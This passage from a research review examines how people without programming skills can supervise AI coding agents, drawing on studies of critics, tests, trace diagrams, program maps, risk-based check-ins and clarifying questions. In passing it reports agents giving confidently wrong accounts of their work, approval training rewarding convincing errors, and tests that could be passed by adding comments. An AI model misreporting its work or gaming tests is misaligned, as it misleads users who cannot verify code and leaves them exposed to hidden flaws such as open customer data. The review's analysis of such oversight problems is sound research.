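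That last shortcut puts the developer in nearly the same position as the restaurant owner, which suggests that being able to read code is less useful outside the area someone knows. The developers also said that careful review wears people down because there was a lot of agent code, they understood it less well than their own, and each correction could change things elsewhere, so they had to review it all again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which leave less to check than a whole program does.

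Most of these shortcuts depend on the agent's own account of its work. One developer estimated that his agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Training on people's approval can make this worse, because it may reward errors that people find convincing. The owner depends on such accounts even more than the developers do. If the agent tells her at the end that the guest list is private, she can't check the code to see whether that's true.

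Researchers have built tools to help users supervise coding agents, but most of the tests so far have left out non-experts. The trial of Vibe-GUIDE, which maps the program, admitted only people with programming training or a software job. VibeTrace, which shows the agent's steps, was tested with people who already used coding agents. Hedwig, which decides when the agent should stop and ask, has not been tested with users, and its designers based it on a survey of software engineers.

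### Asking a second model to find the faults

The owner could ask another AI to look for problems, either as a lone critic or in a debate with a second model. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Deng and colleagues' audit was in effect a large trial of AI critics on code, because AI agents did the searching.

1. Two different agents examined each application, each with two sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws.
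2. The researchers, with AI help, merged the duplicates and dropped flaws that the AI had not introduced. This left 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether an attacker could actually reach each flaw, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. It discarded the clearly invalid reports and passed on 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers, both with security expertise, reviewed these and ended up with 1,186.

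So only 56% of the distinct complaints survived to the end, but 92% of those the checking agent passed on did. The owner would get a list of about six complaints, nearly all real, instead of about eleven, nearly half of them doubtful. She could tell her coding agent to fix everything on the shorter list with hardly any need to understand the items. The search took about 40 minutes of computing per application, so she could repeat it after large changes. She would still not know which flaws every auditor had missed, and she would need to check that the repairs worked.

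It probably matters that the critics were told to look for security flaws and that a separate agent tested their claims. Most people do less when they ask an agent to check its own work. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence when their answers agree. That agreement is weaker evidence if the agents make the same mistakes. If each misses a given flaw 30% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. If they share a blind spot, both may miss it 30% of the time, and the second agent then raises the developer's confidence without catching anything the first missed. All six of Wu and colleagues' agents left most of their working code open to attack, so shared blind spots seem likely, at least among agents that haven't been told to consider security.

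Debate is harder for the owner, because she has to decide which model is right. Suppose one model argues that strangers can read her guest list and the other argues that the server blocks them. If they exchange points about authentication code, she can only go by which sounds more convincing. But the first model could also give her the address of the list and ask her to open it on a phone that has never logged in. If the names and numbers appear, she knows that strangers can read them. A critic is most useful to a non-expert when it can show her how to see the problem for herself.

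### Examples the user can confirm

The same idea works before anyone suspects a fault. The agent can write down what the program should do in particular situations, in ordinary sentences, and turn each sentence into an automatic test. For the restaurant, some of the sentences might be:

- A guest who cancels 49 hours before the booking gets the full deposit back.
- A guest who cancels 47 hours before gets nothing back.
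- When two guests try to pay for the last table at the same moment, one gets the table and the site doesn't charge the other.
- Someone who has not logged in and opens the address of the guest list sees a login page and no names.

The owner can judge each of these sentences and correct any she disagrees with, for example if she would rather offer the second guest a place on a waiting list. The tests can then run after each change, replacing much of the repeated checking that wears developers down.

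She still has to take two things on trust. One is that each test checks what its sentence describes. Even specialists can get this wrong. Wu and colleagues took many of their cases from an existing collection that came with tests, and their security experts found that many of these tests inspected the code's text rather than its behaviour, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests and made sure each security test failed on the flawed program and passed on the repaired one. The owner could do something similar without reading any code. She could ask the agent to remove the login check from a copy of the site, then see whether the test fails.

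The other is that the list is complete. The refund examples follow from a rule she knows, but the guest-list example is there only because somebody thought of it. Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of how much a list can leave out. Its tasks averaged about eleven tests of ordinary functions each, and code that passed all of them usually failed the security tests. A developer in the interviews thought that if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code again. That is probably right, but then the whole difficulty is making that guarantee. Neither the benchmark nor the interviews included a test of such sentences on people without programming experience, which would be an easy and useful experiment.

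### Watching the agent's steps

VibeTrace draws a coding agent's work as a diagram. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, designed the system after interviewing 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' own summaries and wanted a record of what the agents had done. Each step, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, appears as a symbol, with arrows to the steps that followed. Steps that took longer have bigger symbols, and failed steps are red. The user can open a step to see its details, or go back to an earlier step and give a new instruction there. The agent then continues along a new branch, without losing the work that came before it.

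To test the diagram, Yan and colleagues took ten records of real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Twenty people with coding-agent experience answered five questions using the diagram and five using the ordinary text log. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question on average, and 76% right with the log, taking just under 100 seconds.

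This is a clear improvement in reading a record, although a raw text log is a weak baseline. It is weaker evidence about judging a program, because each question already pointed to something worth finding. No diagram would show the booking site's race condition in red, because the agent wrote the code, the code ran, and no step failed. A diagram of what the agent did is little help in noticing what it left out.

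Two cases from a further trial with eight expert users suggest what a non-expert could get out of the system. In one, the agent failed to produce a web page at the end of a long investigation. The user opened three red steps, saw that the first failure had done no harm, and worked out that the other two both happened because the agent lacked permission to write files. The owner would struggle to do this, although the agent's final summary did list the causes. In the other case, the agent had built a meal suggestion application whose colours and style the user disliked. He went back to the point just before the building started and told the agent to ask about design first. Someone who can't program could do the same if they had an opinion about the design and a way to find the right point in the record.

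### A map of the program

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a map that shows what the program consists of instead of what the agent did. The map has up to about eight cards, each with a plain-language name and a short description of something the program does. Labelled arrows show how the parts work together. For the restaurant, there might be cards for bookings, deposits and the guest list. When the agent changes a part, that part's card lights up, so if a request for new colours had also altered the deposits, the owner would notice and could ask why.

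The trial compared eight developers who had the map with eight who had only a chat window. Both groups used the same agent to add three features that built on one another to an existing program, then took a test of their understanding of the result. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, which is not evidence of a difference in overall understanding with so few people. The kind of understanding may have differed, since developers with the map earned more of their points on how parts of the program relate and fewer on the exact locations of things in the code. They also kept up their pace, while those with only the chat window took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first.

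The low scores in both groups are at least as interesting. The participants had programming training or software jobs, most used AI coding tools several times a day, and they had spent the past hour directing the work. They all finished every feature, with all the tests passing. Yet they earned little more than a third of the points on a test about the features they had just asked for, so people can evidently get a program to work with very little understanding of it.

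All eight developers who had the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues note that ready-made tasks and visibly passing tests made this easy. These developers trusted the agent slightly less than the other group did, which may be healthy, but they looked to tests and the code itself to judge whether something was correct.

Plain names would help the owner follow what the agent is working on. But a language model draws the map from the code, so she would have to trust the map as well. She also couldn't tell from a "staff login" card next to a "guest list" card whether the server checks the login before it sends the list.

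### Stopping only at risky moments

When an agent asks for approval at every step, users soon approve without thinking. Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to ask only when it matters. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) first surveyed 21 software engineers, and 13 worried about subtle bugs slipping past review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something was risky or unexpected.

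Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it touches anything to do with security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. The method is logistic regression, which combines the features into one number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

Here the $x_i$ are the features, the $w_i$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. $p$ is roughly the chance that this user would approve the action. In Hedwig's demonstration, the action goes ahead silently if $p$ is above 0.90. If $p$ is between 0.20 and 0.90, the action goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for the user to look at later. If $p$ is below 0.20, the agent stops and asks. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each decision by the user. Users can also set fixed rules that apply whatever the value of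 $p$, for example that the agent must never edit a certain folder.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented users. They gave it the decision history of a cautious developer and had it carry out two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. An AI judge decided that four of the changes called for a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to be cautious, stopped for two of the four. The researchers also tested Hedwig with the history of an easygoing developer, for whom the judge required no check-ins. Hedwig still stopped four times, and Claude Code never did. The researchers call the test illustrative, and a single run of 11 changes can't support much stronger conclusions.

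The method has a problem with non-experts that a test on invented developers could not reveal. Hedwig learns what is safe from what the user approves, which makes sense if the user has looked at the change and found it acceptable. The restaurant owner would approve nearly everything, because she wants her site and has no grounds to refuse, and Hedwig would treat her approvals as a sign of trust. In the test, an approval rate of 90% or more was enough for it to infer that the user preferred fewer check-ins. It would still stop for some risky changes, as it did with the easygoing developer, but overall, the less she understood, the less often it would check in with her.

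The check-ins would also have to contain questions she can answer. Suppose the agent wants to change which inputs a function accepts, and the change would let people see the guest list without logging in. If Hedwig stops and describes only the change to the inputs, she can only say yes. She could say no if it described the effect on the guest list.

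## Whether users need to know the problem or know computing

The restaurant owner can answer a question about who should see the guest list because she knows her business. One view is that users mostly need this kind of knowledge, since the agent can supply the computing. The main evidence for this view is usage data from Anthropic. The opposing view is that knowing computing still helps users, even those who never look at the code. The main evidence for that view is an experiment at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland.

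### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and answered fixed questions about it, and the researchers saw only totals over many users.

The model rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on five levels from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the unusual month-end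 case that the script gets wrong.

The model also rated whether users had achieved their goals fully, partly or not at all. "Verified success" required full success and at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a commit (a saved change to the project) that matched the work. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions with no clear goal.

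People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is roughly the division of labour that the first view would predict. The outcomes also depended on the user's rated expertise:

| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate up |
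| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate up |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate up |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

A troubled session shows clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. An abandoned session ended in failure without producing any code. The rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of user. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the task seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

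Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. They reached at least partial success 89% and 88% of the time, respectively. Anthropic concludes that steering Claude well depends more on domain expertise than on being able to write code.

Experts also got more work out of each message. A typical novice prompt led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. Much of this difference probably comes from the kinds of work the two groups do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41% more actions (1.09⁴), compared with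 140% more in the raw figures.

### Reading expertise from a transcript

These ratings count whatever knowledge the task calls for, without separating knowledge of the problem from knowledge of computing. More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code. The engineer is a beginner because Rust is new to her, which is a gap in her knowledge of computing. Anthropic's sample of an expert conversation shows deep knowledge of a codebase. So the difference between 15% and 28–33% is good evidence that relevant knowledge helps, but weak evidence about which kind.

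The comparison of occupations is more relevant to the question, but a job is a poor guide to what someone knows about computing. Many scientists and financial analysts can program, and those who choose a coding agent are probably more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

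The overlap between the measures is a more serious problem, because the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as proof of success. The restaurant owner might be equally happy with her site but close the window without saying so, and her session may then have no hard sign of success. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 60% of their sessions, but half of the experts' successes leave a hard sign and only a quarter of the novices' do. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, close to the published figures. This can't fully explain the gap, because novices also do worse on partial success, which needs no hard sign. But a smooth session may also make its user look more expert than they are.

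Novices may also bring different tasks. Two sessions can involve the same kind of work at a similar estimated value and still differ a lot in difficulty. In troubled sessions, the average value of the task roughly doubles from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, so experts seem to get stuck on harder problems, which would, if anything, lower their recovery rate. The abandonment figures are harder to interpret, because someone who tries a half-formed idea for ten minutes and drops it may have lost very little.

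Anthropic could not see what happened to the code after a session ended. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) linked almost 18,000 public sessions to the code that developers then committed. An AI judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, but only about 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into commits. A session can therefore look successful in the transcript even if the user throws away much of its code. Discarded code isn't necessarily a failure, though, since a first attempt may show the developer what to ask for next.

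Users may also keep code that they should have thrown away. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its output survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could be because the code was better or because users checked it less. Committed code can contain the same hidden security flaws that auditors have found in vibe-coded sites. The users in the study are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, so they are probably better at checking code than the restaurant owner.

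### An experiment with the code hidden

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested people's knowledge directly instead of inferring it from a conversation. They recruited 100 students from ETH and the University of Zurich. The study was preregistered: they published their questions and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

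Each student took three tests. The computing test had 12 questions on definitions, what a piece of code does and how to complete it, and was written not to favour any programming language. The writing test was a 300- to 450-word essay explaining a technical concept to an educated non-expert. The reasoning test had 16 puzzles, such as continuing a series of letters or rotating a shape.

The students also built programs by prompting an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They could see the program running but never its code, and the researchers blurred the live display of the agent's output. One task was to copy an existing program, another was to add features to a program, and a third involved a toy whose labels gave no hint of its purpose. The students received no written requirements, because they could have pasted them into the chat. Instead, they explored a working sample and described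 what they wanted in their own words. One researcher then graded each feature of the finished programs without knowing who had made them.

The average score on the building tasks was 45 out of 100. Scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computing knowledge and 0.29 with writing, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A student one standard deviation above average on the computing test scored about seven points above average on the building tasks.

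Some of this might come from general reasoning, which could help with all of the tests. To allow for that, Thorgeirsson and colleagues calculated partial correlations. If $x$ is the computing score, $y$ the building score and $z$ the reasoning score, then

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.386 - 0.417 \times 0.352}{\sqrt{(1-0.417^2)(1-0.352^2)}} \approx 0.28.$$

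The correlation for computing was therefore 0.28 after the adjustment and remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and did not.

The adjustment is probably incomplete, because the reasoning test was short and rather unreliable. Its internal consistency, a measure of how closely scores on its questions correlate, was only 0.625, where 1 would be perfect. A standard correction for noise in the reasoning test lowers the 0.28 to about 0.20. Correcting for noise in the computing test as well raises it to about 0.25. So computing knowledge probably has a modest link of its own with success.

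It's less clear that computing matters more than writing. In a model with both test scores, computing accounted for 12.5% of the differences in performance that writing did not explain, and writing accounted for 5.9% of those that computing did not explain. But the margins of error for the two effects overlap a great deal. Together, the two tests explained only about 21% of the differences between students, so other factors accounted for most of them.

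Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computing knowledge helps people who can't see the code because computing courses teach students to break a problem into parts, or give them a vocabulary for describing how a program should behave. Familiarity with AI is an unlikely explanation, because students who used language models more frequently did slightly worse on the tasks, and how often they used them was unrelated to their computing scores. Students whose prompts an expert graded as clearer tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.48. Prompt quality could account for about half of the link between writing and performance, but the researchers did not report the same analysis for computing.

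All the students had completed an introductory computing course and had used language models for programming. The experiment therefore compares people who know more computing with people who know less, and it included nobody like the restaurant owner, who knows none. If the first few lessons matter most, as the difference Anthropic found between novices and intermediates might suggest, the experiment understates her disadvantage. The design is also correlational, so it can't rule out that students who did well in computing were more patient or more interested in making a program work.

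The tasks were also small and visual. The experts who proposed most of them were told to keep each one to about 10 to 15 minutes and to avoid server programming. A booking site needs a server, which is where double bookings and open guest lists occur. Some students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution, so the results also depended on speed.

Most importantly for the disagreement, the experiment did not measure domain knowledge, and its tasks required very little of it. The sample program showed every feature that the students had to reproduce, and a banner appeared if they had missed one. The experts also took care to propose tasks that required no local or cultural knowledge. This was sensible for a fair test of computing and writing, but the results therefore can't show whether knowing computing is more useful than knowing the problem.

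### How professionals keep control

Professional developers know a lot about computing, so how they use that knowledge with an agent may show which parts of it are useful. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

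The developers planned before they built and gave the agent only a few steps at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. A step here is an instruction, such as adding a button, and one instruction can require the agent to read several files, edit two of them and run the tests. Small steps can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's data, in which expert users set off longer chains of actions. Someone who describes a small job precisely can keep the agent working for longer without handing over any important decisions.

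Nine of the 13 worked on something within their expertise and reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the coding and didn't necessarily read the result, but they still supervised it. Two refused to let the agent install some software packages, and one used a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, to track down a fault. One of the three also checked that each part of the agent's plan could be tested together with the rest.

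These three cases are more relevant to non-experts than the nine careful reviews. The developers' computing knowledge helped them even though they didn't read all the code, because they knew that an extra package can cause problems and that a plan should include ways to test it. The restaurant owner doesn't know this, and running a restaurant won't teach her, but it's much less to learn than a programming language.

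Eleven of the 13 developers and 65 of the 99 survey respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. But the survey also gives the first view some support. In 15 of the 17 responses that mentioned business logic or tasks requiring domain knowledge, respondents considered agents unsuitable for such work. So these professionals didn't think the agent could supply knowledge of the problem, at least in 2025.

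Huang and colleagues did not compare the developers' results with those of people who exercised less control, so their study shows how professionals work and what they believe, but not how much this control improves their programs. They sent their survey to people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and only 6% replied. A University of Chicago study of the coding tool Cursor offers a little more support. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, the study found that more experienced developers plan more before coding and accept agents' code about 6% more often for each standard deviation of experience. They may give better instructions or recognise good code more quickly, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the code is sound.

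### How both findings can hold

How much computing knowledge appears to matter depends on what a study measures. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that it mattered a lot on one measure and hardly at all on another, among the same students. In the study, 54 computer science students took a quiz on web programming and then built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that wrote the code, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets.

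Among students who used the agent, the quiz predicted how well they understood the code but not how well the finished game met the requirements. Among students who used the chatbot, it predicted both. The agent therefore appears to have made a computing background irrelevant to the quality of the game, but no less important for understanding the code.

The result for the finished games differs from the one in Zurich, where computing knowledge predicted performance even though an agent wrote all the code. One likely reason is that Balepur and colleagues provided written requirements, and about 79% of the prompts to the agent copied them. The Zurich experiment was designed to prevent such copying. Perhaps computing knowledge helps most with turning a rough idea into a description that an agent can follow, and matters less when someone else has written the description. But the agent group had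 only about 27 students, and nearly all of them did well on the game, so there was little variation for a quiz to predict.

The table compares the four main studies.

| Study | Knowledge | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apparent expertise at the task, and inferred occupation | People who chose to use Claude Code | Success, as a model judged it from the transcript |
| Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Test scores in computing, writing and reasoning | Students with at least one computing course | Visible features of small programs |
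| Huang and colleagues | Professional experience, with no less experienced group for comparison | Developers with at least three years' experience | Working habits and opinions |
| Balepur and colleagues | Quiz score in web programming | Computer science students | Meeting written requirements, and understanding the code |

The two views are compatible. An accountant may get a better bookkeeping script from an agent than a programmer who doesn't know bookkeeping rules would, and she might do even better if she knew some computing. Anthropic's data can't show how much a computing course would improve her results, and the Zurich experiment had no task whose rules only an accountant would know.

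The restaurant site also needs both kinds of knowledge, sometimes for a single decision, such as what to do when two guests want the last table. None of the four studies had experts look for faults that the users couldn't see, and we would expect computing knowledge to matter most for those faults. The studies may therefore understate the harm from the owner's ignorance of computing.

Better agents could change how much each kind of knowledge matters by handling such faults without being told. Anthropic's comparison of occupations showed little sign of this. Software workers and others both became more successful over the seven months, but the five-point gap between them neither widened nor narrowed. Seven months is a short time, though, and newer models have come out since.

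### An experiment that varies both

To test whether users need to know the problem or know computing, researchers could invent a business and randomly choose which participants learn its rules. For example, a boat-hire firm could have its own rules on deposits, storm warnings and damaged boats, which nobody would know beforehand. Simply comparing restaurant owners with programmers would not settle the question, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

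The participants would be people who can't program. Half, chosen at random, would spend an hour learning how the firm works. A separate random draw would choose half of all participants for an hour on computing in plain language, covering what can happen when two customers book at once, why a page isn't private just because nothing links to it, and why it's worth testing old features after a change. Anyone not chosen for a lesson would spend that hour on something unrelated. One group would therefore learn only about the business, one only about computing, one about both and one about neither.

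Everyone would then get the same coding agent and the same short request from the firm, with no sample program to copy or list of requirements to paste in. They could all consult the firm's handbook, just as they could all draw on the agent's knowledge of computing. Otherwise people without the business lesson would fail simply because they couldn't find out the rules. With the handbook available, the experiment tests whether prior knowledge helps people who could also look things up or ask.

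Two sets of graders would examine each program without knowing which lessons its maker had taken. One set would check whether the program follows the firm's rules. The other, all software engineers, would look for hidden defects from a list fixed in advance. They would submit two bookings for the same boat at the same instant, try to open customer records without logging in, and interrupt a refund halfway through. A week later, the firm would change one of its rules, the participants would have the agent update the program, and the graders would repeat every test. Much of this design already exists in Balepur and colleagues' study, which has a background quiz, a grading list hidden from participants, and a later task that extends the program.

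The results would fit a simple model:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 DC$$

Here $D$ is 1 for people who took the business lesson and 0 for the rest, and $C$ is defined the same way for the computing lesson. The researchers would fit the model twice, once with $Y$ as the share of the firm's rules that work and once with $Y$ as the share of hidden defects avoided. If users mainly need to know the problem and agents supply the computing knowledge, $\beta_1$ should be large for the rules and $\beta_2$ close to zero for both outcomes. If computing knowledge still helps, $\beta_2$ should be clearly positive, especially for hidden defects. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that each lesson helps more when people have also taken the other.

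About 128 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation from either lesson. Detecting a $\beta_3$ of the same size would take about 500 participants, because it depends on differences between four smaller groups. Having experts grade that many would be expensive, but the engineers could automate many of their attacks.

An hour's lesson teaches little compared with years of running a business or writing software, so deeper knowledge might have an effect even if a lesson had none. A second group of real business owners and programmers would help test this, although nobody could assign their knowledge at random. Running the experiment with both an older agent and a current one would also be useful. If the computing lesson prevented defects only with the older agent, that would be good evidence that agents had begun to supply this knowledge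 themselves.

Before grading, the researchers should also ask participants how likely they think it is that their program has a serious fault. Even if the computing lesson doesn't reduce the number of defects, it might make people more doubtful about a program that seems to work. They could then ask an engineer to look at the site before it takes customers' money.

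## Whether an agent should ask before it starts or while it works

The restaurant owner's knowledge of deposits and no-shows helps only if the agent asks for it while the program is still easy to change. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the agent asks all its questions before writing any code. This suits the owner, who can spare half an hour on a quiet Monday but doesn't want messages during Saturday's dinner service. Asking first also keeps the agent from spending hours on a wrong guess. But some questions come up only once work is under way. If the payment company's system refuses to refund deposits older than three months, the agent may not find out until it first tests a refund, so no one would know to ask the owner about it before then.

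Two benchmarks from 2026 differ on when an agent should ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) require agents to ask all their questions before they write any code. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed *HiL-Bench* (Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark) so that agents discover most information gaps only by exploring, and they call asking every question first a "degenerate strategy".

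### A hundred freelance jobs

Li and colleagues took 100 software jobs from Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, each of which had cost the client at least $4,000. Clients may not be available to answer questions throughout such long projects, so the researchers wanted to know how well an agent can learn what it needs at the start and then work alone. Each task begins with an incomplete request and a folder of files.

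1. The coding agent reads the files and questions a simulated client, which has the complete requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes but can't start building. Another model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.
2. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the conversation ends for good. The experimenters then start two separate runs from everything the agent has learned.
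3. In one run, the agent builds the software. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test, a test of whether the program does what the client asked for.
4. In the other run, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants, 512 over the whole benchmark. An AI judge gives full, half or no credit for each answer.

The runs are separate because the questions could reveal requirements. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund learns that some don't.

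GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, passing 39% and scoring 73.2%. Passing is a strict standard. Astra missed about 57 of the 512 individual requirements, an average of fewer than two for each of its 33 failed tasks.

To measure how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions.

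| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's results with only the request and with full information differ by 69 percentage points (75 − 6). Asking questions closed 43 points of that gap (49 − 6), or about 62%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, asking questions closed 34 of 66 points, or about 52%.

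These large gains probably overstate how much questions would help the restaurant owner. The acceptance tests depend on how each program starts and what form its inputs and outputs take, and the agent had to get some of these details from the client. Without them, a program could fail the tests even if it did everything the client cared about. The owner has no opinion about such details, and her site won't have to pass automatic tests that require particular choices. Unlike the simulated client, she would also have no second model to correct her answers. That model fixed about 258 wrong replies across 4,418 questions.

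The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model, although the agent could have kept asking. Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in models that interviewed users freely. How well asking first works therefore depends on how well the agent judges when it has asked enough.

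The original Upwork conversations also give some support for asking early. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69.2% of the requirements clients revealed after the initial request came out in the first quarter of the time between the first message and the last. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer began to code, so clients may have revealed some of these requirements during the work. The rest, almost a third, came out later, and a freelancer who had stopped listening by then would have missed them.

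### Asking first compared with asking throughout

Li and colleagues also tested timing by giving the same two models the same 100 tasks but letting them switch between asking and coding at any point. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% when it asked first to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked first, and 7 others only when it could ask throughout.

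The extra freedom hurt, which is surprising because an agent that can ask at any time could still ask everything at the start. The agents also understood the client less well. Luna's score on questions about requirements fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and Flash's from 73.2% to 50.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when questions, replies and code revisions are mixed together. A simpler possibility is that agents that are free to start coding do so early and ask less.

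SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, gives some support to the first explanation. The best models solved roughly half of its tasks when the user stated everything at once, but only a quarter when the user revealed requirements during the work. Even the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forgot some requirements along the way, so receiving information piecemeal seems to be a problem for strong models too. However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of when the agent asks questions, because the user also reacts to what the agent builds.

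The timing test used the two cheapest of Li and colleagues' nine models, which cost about 10 cents per task, compared with $5.39 for GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might lose much less by asking questions throughout the task, but it would still have to gain something from the later ones to justify interrupting the owner.

### Gaps that appear on the way

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing programs and half database queries. Trained annotators took complete tasks and planted 1,131 gaps in them, usually three to five per task. About 42% are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

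Many gaps in a request don't show until work starts. For example, one request depends on an overall rating, but the database has seven rating columns with similar names. An agent that hasn't opened the database has no reason to ask which column the user means.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague answers questions about the planted gaps and replies to any other question only that it is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without these answers and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time with them. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied and then when it had to decide what to ask.

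| Model | Database, all answers supplied | Database, agent decides | Software, all answers supplied | Software, agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of these tasks but didn't find out what they needed to know. Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, more than three times the best result in the table, but only 27% of the database tasks.

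Pass rates fall this far partly because an agent has to fill every gap in a task. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of finding each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 36%, close to the 39% it scored.

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measure how well it chooses its questions. Recall is the share of the planted gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

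$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 4/5 (80%), but its precision is 4/50 (8%). Its Ask-F1 is therefore (2 × 0.08 × 0.80)/(0.08 + 0.80), or about 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with ten questions would score 53%. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 of the four models in the table, 57.5%, with a precision of 54.3%. Its Ask-F1 fell to 29.9% in the software tasks because it asked about fewer of the gaps and only about a quarter of its questions found one.

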